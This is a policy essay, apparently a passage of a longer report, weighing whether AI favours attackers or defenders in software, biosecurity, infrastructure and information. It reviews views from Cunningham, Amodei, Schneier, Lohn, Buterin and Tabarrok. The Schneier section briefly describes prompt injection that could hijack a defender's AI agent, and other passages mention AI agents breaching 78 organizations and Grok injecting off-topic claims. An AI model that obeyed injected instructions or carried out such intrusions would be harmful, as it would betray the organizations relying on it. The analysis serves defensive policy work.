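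Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods lets ministers order corrections or removals, and within months they had used it against opposition politicians. The government replies that a correction order normally leaves the original statement online and that whoever made it can appeal to the courts. Private control also has dangers. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. The change was so clumsy that people noticed it within hours, and the company reversed it.

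Even spam filtering raises the problem of central control. Researchers at North Carolina State University found that during the 2020 US elections Gmail sent a much larger share of Republican than Democratic campaign emails to spam, while Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic ones. Google denied any political intent, and the Federal Election Commission later dismissed a Republican complaint. People tolerate central control more readily in spam filtering, probably because they can open the spam folder or switch to another provider.

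X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes, so outsiders can check how it chooses which notes to show. Bluesky lets users subscribe to labeling services run by independent groups and decide whether to hide, flag or ignore the posts those groups label. This spreads the power to filter among many people, and users can drop a bad labeler. But someone who already believes a false claim has little reason to subscribe to a service that would flag it.

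## Does AI help defenders more in some domains than in others?

Spammers use AI to polish their messages and Google uses it to catch them, so the fact that AI is good at a task doesn't show which side benefits. Better tools help defenders more when they can fix a weakness permanently than when they can only monitor it.

### Four models of who gains

The economist Tom Cunningham has sketched four simple models of attack and defense, in notes he calls "enormously loose". In two of them the attacker searches for holes, and in the other two the attacker forges something.

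| The attacker | The defender | Who gains as AI improves | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for holes | Plugs them | Defender | The holes run out |
| Searches for holes | Watches them | Attacker | Known holes outnumber what the defender can watch |
| Forges items | Verifies the quality of the item itself | Defender | A perfect test catches every bad item |
| Forges items | Examines items for signs of where they came from | Attacker | A perfect forgery has no telltale signs |

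Each extra hour of searching finds fewer new flaws, so they run out. If AI makes both sides better at searching, a defender who fixes every flaw they find eventually leaves the attacker nothing to find, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. Mozilla's work on Firefox fits this pattern because it fixed flaws about as fast as AI found them, though nobody knows how many remain. Open-source maintainers have fallen far behind, and an attacker with a similar AI model could look for the flaws they haven't patched.

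How much attackers gain from cheaper searching also depends on how quickly the flaws run out. Cunningham conjectures that attackers keep searching until another hour costs more than it brings in, though he hasn't finished the proof. Suppose the first day of searching a program finds flaws worth $10,000 to an attacker, and each day costs $1,000. If every further day finds half as much as the day before, it pays to search for four days. If the value falls more slowly, to half of the first day's value on the second day, a third on the third and so on, it pays to search for ten. If AI cuts the cost to $100 a day, the attacker searches for seven days in the first case and 100 in the second. Each new method still turns up hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel, so attackers probably have reason to keep searching it for a long time.

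Industrial plants often can't stop their machinery to install patches, so they have to monitor known flaws instead. If a plant's staff can monitor 20 flaws and AI increases the number known to both sides from 20 to 200, attackers can choose among 180 that nobody is watching. In practice, plants have done better than this example suggests, because attackers have working exploits for very few industrial flaws, and a team that guesses correctly which ones matter can concentrate on those. One barrier between networks can also protect every machine behind it. Both advantages shrink if AI makes it easy to build exploits for the other flaws.

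Cunningham's example of verification is a buyer who inspects part of a cargo of wool. The wool's quality depends only on the wool, so a better test always helps the buyer. Screening DNA orders is similar, because whether a sequence makes a dangerous protein depends mostly on the sequence. But today's screening tools can't reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein would do. Until they can, a better design tool may help an attacker more than a slightly better screening tool helps a supplier.

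If a generated clip looks exactly like a real recording, no analysis of the pixels can tell them apart. Some detectors already do no better than guessing on clips from recent video generators. A camera's digital signature avoids this problem because viewers can check it instead of judging the pixels. Gmail similarly checks a sender's record, which may be why Cunningham's guess that AI would favor mass spammers has not come true for Gmail so far. His guess that AI would favor phishing aimed at one person seems more accurate.

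### Where the time goes

Cunningham notes that fast-changing technology favors attackers, but none of his four models includes time. Suppose a company needs 30 days to find a flaw in its software, 14 to write a fix, 20 to check it and 43 to install it everywhere. The 43 days is Verizon's median for flaws already under attack, and the other figures are illustrative. Now suppose AI makes finding the flaw and writing the fix ten times faster.

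| Step | Days before AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 | 3 |
| Write the fix | 14 | 1.4 |
| Check it | 20 | 20 |
| Install it | 43 | 43 |
| Total | 107 | 67.4 |

The defender gets 37% faster, while an attacker who does everything on a computer gets the full tenfold gain. If finding the flaw and building an exploit used to take 60 days, it now takes six, and the attacker's lead grows from 47 days to about 61. If the attack used to take 120 days, the defender would have finished 13 days before the attacker but now finishes 55 days after. The defender's position gets worse whenever the attack originally took more than 44 days, the combined length of the two steps that AI speeds up for the defender.

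Even if finding the flaw and writing the patch took no time, the defender would still need 63 days. Cutting installation from 43 days to two would save 41 days, slightly more than AI saved on finding and writing together.

The same arithmetic gives very different results in other domains. The table shows the results if AI makes the discovery, writing or design work ten times faster and everything else stays the same.

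| Defense | Time before AI | Time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Note on a health post | About 18 hours | About 8 hours | 53% |
| Company software | 107 days | 67 days | 37% |
| Plant that stops for maintenance every four years | 794 days | 754 days | 5% |
| COVID-19 vaccine, from genome to first authorization | 326 days | 324 days | Under 1% |

The plant goes through the same first three steps as the company, then waits an average of two years for its next maintenance stop. Biosecurity and physical infrastructure have the most work that AI can't easily speed up, because people have to fall ill in trials, factories have to make doses and crews have to visit sites. Software has the least such work, but only where updates install automatically. Community Notes save the largest share of time in the table, but a note that arrives after eight hours still misses many readers,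 and some who see it will still believe the claim.

Attackers have physical work too. Somebody making a biological weapon has to grow and handle the pathogen, and Aum Shinrikyo failed at this despite having money and trained scientists. AI can give advice but can't make cells grow ten times faster. Someone attacking a refinery with a drone has to obtain and launch it. The full tenfold gain therefore applies mainly to attacks on software and to some kinds of deception. A contagious pathogen is a partial exception, because it spreads without further work once released.

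### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes both sides start at the same moment. A developer who scans code before releasing it can find a flaw, then write and check the fix, before any customer has the flaw, so there is no patch to install. In that case AI's gains go almost entirely to the defender. If an attacker instead waits for a patch and works backward from it, as in the PaperCut campaign, how quickly the defender found the flaw makes no difference. Only the 43 days of installation matter, and AI has shortened the attacker's work but not the installation.

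The result also assumes that checking and installing stay slow. If automatic tests cut checking to two days and automatic updates cut installation to two, the total with AI falls to 8.4 days. The faster attacker above takes six days, so a defender with a head start of just over 2.4 days would win.

The calculation leaves out cost. Caleb Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, that the most capable models take a lot of computing power to run. Suppose a thorough search costs $10,000 per system. A company with 1,000 systems would pay $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could search only ten of them for $100,000. This is a bigger problem for programs and settings that only one company uses than for shared software like PHP, where one search can protect millions of servers.

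Withers also expects attackers to tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders can. An agent that breaks one in every 100 computers it touches may be good enough for a thief, but a hospital can't let it install patches. This is one reason to doubt that checking patches will speed up as much as finding vulnerabilities has.

However, attackers have also been slowed by steps that AI may now remove. Many experts expected devastating cyberattacks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the attacks played a fairly small part. Withers attributes this partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of labor that a sophisticated operation takes. An attacker who can automate that work gains more than a defender who still has to wait for scheduled maintenance.

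### Amodei on biology and cyberattacks

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects little from biological defense in the near future. He argues that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across huge numbers of people, and that much of the damage happens before they can respond.

Amodei's fear also rests on who would attack. So far, most people with the skill to make a biological weapon have had careers to lose and no wish to kill strangers, while people who do want to kill strangers have lacked the skill. AI could give them that skill. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Amodei therefore wants to prevent attacks, mainly with safeguards on AI models, and hopes that cleaner air and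 faster vaccines will later shift the balance toward defenders.

He is more optimistic about cyberattacks, where he sees "at least some hope" that defenders can keep up if they invest properly. He also expects cyberattacks to kill far fewer people. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes the cyber threat as already present. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reports that he cites Claude Mythos Preview as proof and writes of "very real risks" to cybersecurity.

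Self-spreading attacks exist in both software and biology, so they can't explain the whole difference between the two. NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukrainian businesses in 2017, copied itself around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage. But three months before the attack, Microsoft had released a patch for one of the flaws it used, and victims could wipe and rebuild their computers. A COVID-19 vaccine took most of a year to develop, and doctors can't always reverse the harm a disease does.

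The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that the people who could use AI to make a weapon may not want to. The work takes months, and the pathogen is hard to aim and might infect its maker. He replies that the motive to make one only has to appear once. That is a fair answer about the size of the risk, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely an attack is in any given year.

He partly concedes a weakness in his preferred remedy. Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological requests account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, so competitors can save money by leaving theirs out. He wants legislation to stop that, but attackers can also choose among models from many countries, as the PaperCut attacker did with DeepSeek's. He also cites an experiment in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The American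 policy of November 2026 should improve screening for federally funded buyers. Both model filters and order screening are likely to leak eventually, so they are most valuable for giving the slow defenses more time.

### Schneier's conditions for optimism

Schneier thinks software could come to favor defenders, because once a defender finds and patches a flaw, no attacker can use it again. He expects this first in new software, including "instant software", his term for programs that an AI writes on request for one person or company. An outside attacker usually can't get the code of such a program to study, and a flaw in it affects few people.

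That advantage could be smaller than it looks. Schneier himself says that AI-written code is now full of vulnerabilities and that people will upload programs to shared libraries, where attackers can read them. If a few models write most of the world's small programs, they may repeat the same mistakes, which attackers could learn to look for.

His optimism depends on several things he calls unknown. One is whether AI can find flaws in commercial programs without their source code. The PaperCut attacker's agents worked from copies of a commercial product, which suggests that it can, although comparing two versions is much easier than searching one from scratch. Another is how common flaws are. Few serious ones have turned up in curl, but hundreds are still turning up in the Linux kernel. He also asks whether AI will learn to write secure code. The audit of Ubuntu's new Rust commands shows that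 even careful programmers using a safer language can introduce new kinds of flaw.

The most important unknown in the calculation above is how fast defenders can produce reliable updates and customers can install them. The slow spread of the PHP patch was discouraging, and AI had no obvious way to speed it up.

Finally, defenders' own AI systems could become targets. Attackers can hide instructions in a document or web page that an AI reads, a trick known as *prompt injection*, and Schneier is not sure anybody will ever solve it. An AI agent with permission to change every computer in a company would be very attractive to hijack, much like SolarWinds' update channel. Companies may therefore want a person to approve its changes, which would bring back some of the delay.

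Even if software becomes more secure, he expects attackers to move "up the stack" to the people who use it. Employees like the one at Arup would then face more of the attacks.

### Lohn's two lists

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected nine scholarly arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and considered how AI might change each one. He concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer and called his individual assessments preliminary.

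It can be true of the same company that attackers need only one success to get in and that they must get through every layer of defense to reach its most valuable data. If the company has ten systems that face the internet and each has a 5% chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is 40%. If the attacker then has a 50% chance of getting past each of three internal barriers, the overall chance of reaching the data is only about 5%. AI that helps attackers try more systems raises the 40%, while AI that monitors the internal network can lower their odds at each barrier.

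Another argument on Lohn's lists, that attacks take time and so favor defenders, looks much weaker after 2026 because the PaperCut agents broke into 78 organizations in an hour. The argument that defense involves more bureaucracy, which favors attackers, has held up well. PHP's security team, for example, spent months failing to agree on a fix. Defenders also have the advantage of controlling the layout of their own networks, but the operator of the Polish mobile network had not used a central setting that could have isolated every device.

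Attackers choose whom to attack, when and for what purpose, and this matters most when some defenders are much weaker than others. Better security at well-run banks doesn't protect a school that still runs an old version of PaperCut.

Lohn also doubts that anyone can define one overall balance. It could mean the money each side spends, the damage attackers do, their ability to threaten a stronger country, or the inconvenience of living with passwords and locked-down computers. Published estimates of the cost of attacks don't help much, because the ones he collected earlier differed by a factor of a million. He prefers to ask whether a change moves the balance toward defense, wherever it stands now. That question is easier to answer for one kind of attack at a time. The calculation above suits it because it shows the direction of change, even though its starting figures are rough.

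### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders without giving more power to central authorities. He calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He believes free societies do best where defense is easy, as in Switzerland's mountains, and that people tend to accept a strong ruler as protection where attack is easy.

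Vitalik Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* divides defense into large physical threats, biology, computer security and information. The last two differ in whether people can agree on who the attacker is. They usually can when somebody breaks into a server, but often can't when somebody makes a political claim. This explains much of the difficulty with Community Notes, where raters may disagree about whether a correction is needed.

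For biology, he wants detection, vaccine design and local production to happen within a month of a pandemic starting, while cleaner air slows the spread. The Bundibugyo outbreak showed that making vaccines still takes far longer than that, so cleaner air is the more promising part of the plan.

Buterin's preference for decentralization conflicts with much of the evidence from software. Web hosts such as DreamHost patched PHP quickly because they could act for all their customers at once. Buterin distrusts central institutions because they can be the source of the danger. He says that COVID-19 may have come from virus research funded by several major governments, and he criticizes the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. CrowdStrike's faulty file also supports his argument.

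He has himself described a cost of central defense. Fighting spam pushed most email toward a few large providers and made it hard to run an independent mail server, so users got good filtering but had fewer choices.

Proofs might reduce the conflict, because people would not need to trust whoever wrote or sent an update if anyone's computer could check that it is correct. In *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, Inabinet (2026) reports that Buterin expects AI-assisted formal proof to become one of the most important tools in computer security. He accepts that a proof can miss a wrong assumption, a hardware fault or a weakness in a neighboring system. A proof also would not protect an owner who never installs the update.

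Buterin finds one criticism of his plan most compelling: if AI that matches people at most tasks is only a few years away, there may be no time to build these defenses, so governments would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. In response, he first proposes that courts hold people liable for harm that AI does, including the owners of equipment that an AI takes over during an attack. Companies would then have a reason to patch their servers even when other people would suffer most of the damage. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

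A pause like that would help most where defenses are slow but already planned. Two years is half of a plant's maintenance cycle and long enough for many vaccine trials, but it would do little to help replace buildings' ventilation systems. He also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and considers them the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

Critics of defensive acceleration add that a defense can make whoever has it more willing to attack. A government that has vaccinated its own population against a dangerous germ has less reason to fear releasing it. Cleaner air in every country carries much less of this risk because it also protects the potential victims. Whether a technology is defensive therefore depends partly on who has it.

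### Whether the balance ever changes

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, even when technology changes completely. He notes that the share of people killed in war each year has fluctuated since 1400 without a clear long-run trend. Computing power has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet.

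His explanation for this stability is that attackers have to defend themselves too and that people adapt. Cunningham gives the example of killer drones. If they became common, people would go outside less, so deaths would rise by less than the drones' abilities suggest. Companies adapt similarly when they take servers offline for a day.

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that war deaths don't measure the balance. Defenders had the advantage for much of the First World War, which made it longer and bloodier. Changes in territory might be a better measure. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than any four groups did in prehistory. The worst wars have also become deadlier since 1600, even if the typical one has not.

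Its more important objection is that attackers may need only a temporary advantage, because a society that loses everything in a brief period of weakness gains nothing when the balance later returns to normal. Some attackers also don't share their victims' weaknesses. For example, the criminals who attack PaperCut servers probably don't run PaperCut, so they don't need to develop a defense for it.

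Adaptation costs money, which a count of attacks doesn't measure. Companies that double their security spending and suffer as many break-ins as before are worse off. Adaptation also takes time, so Tabarrok may be right about decades but wrong about the first weeks after a new capability arrives.

### Four domains compared

The differences between domains depend on a few features that AI changes only slowly. One is whether the supply of weaknesses is finite, meaning that defenders can hope to exhaust it. Another is speed of spread, meaning how fast one successful attack can lead to many.

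| | Software | Biosecurity | Physical infrastructure | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control of the fix | Often: a browser maker can update almost every copy, though PHP's maintainers can't | Rarely: each person has to accept a vaccine | Rarely: each owner has to act on site | Split: Google can change a filter for everyone, but nobody can update beliefs |
| Automatable replacement | Often: AI agents translated Bun into Rust in 11 days | No: nobody can replace an immune system | Rarely: crews have to install each transformer | Only for tools: a platform can swap its filter but not its readers |
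| Cheap checking | Partly: tests run quickly but miss bad patches | No: a vaccine trial has to wait for people to fall ill | Rarely: testing a change may mean stopping the plant | Partly: software can check a signature, but people dispute what is true |
| Finite supply of weaknesses | Probably, within one program, if new code adds few flaws | No: pathogens evolve, and attackers may design new ones | No: a substation stays breakable after every repair | No: anybody can invent another false claim |
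| Speed of spread | Very fast: AI agents entered 78 organizations in an hour | Fast if contagious: cases can double every five days | Usually slow: a gunman has to visit each site, though shared passwords and drones speed this up | Fast: a post typically reaches 80% of its audience before a correction appears |
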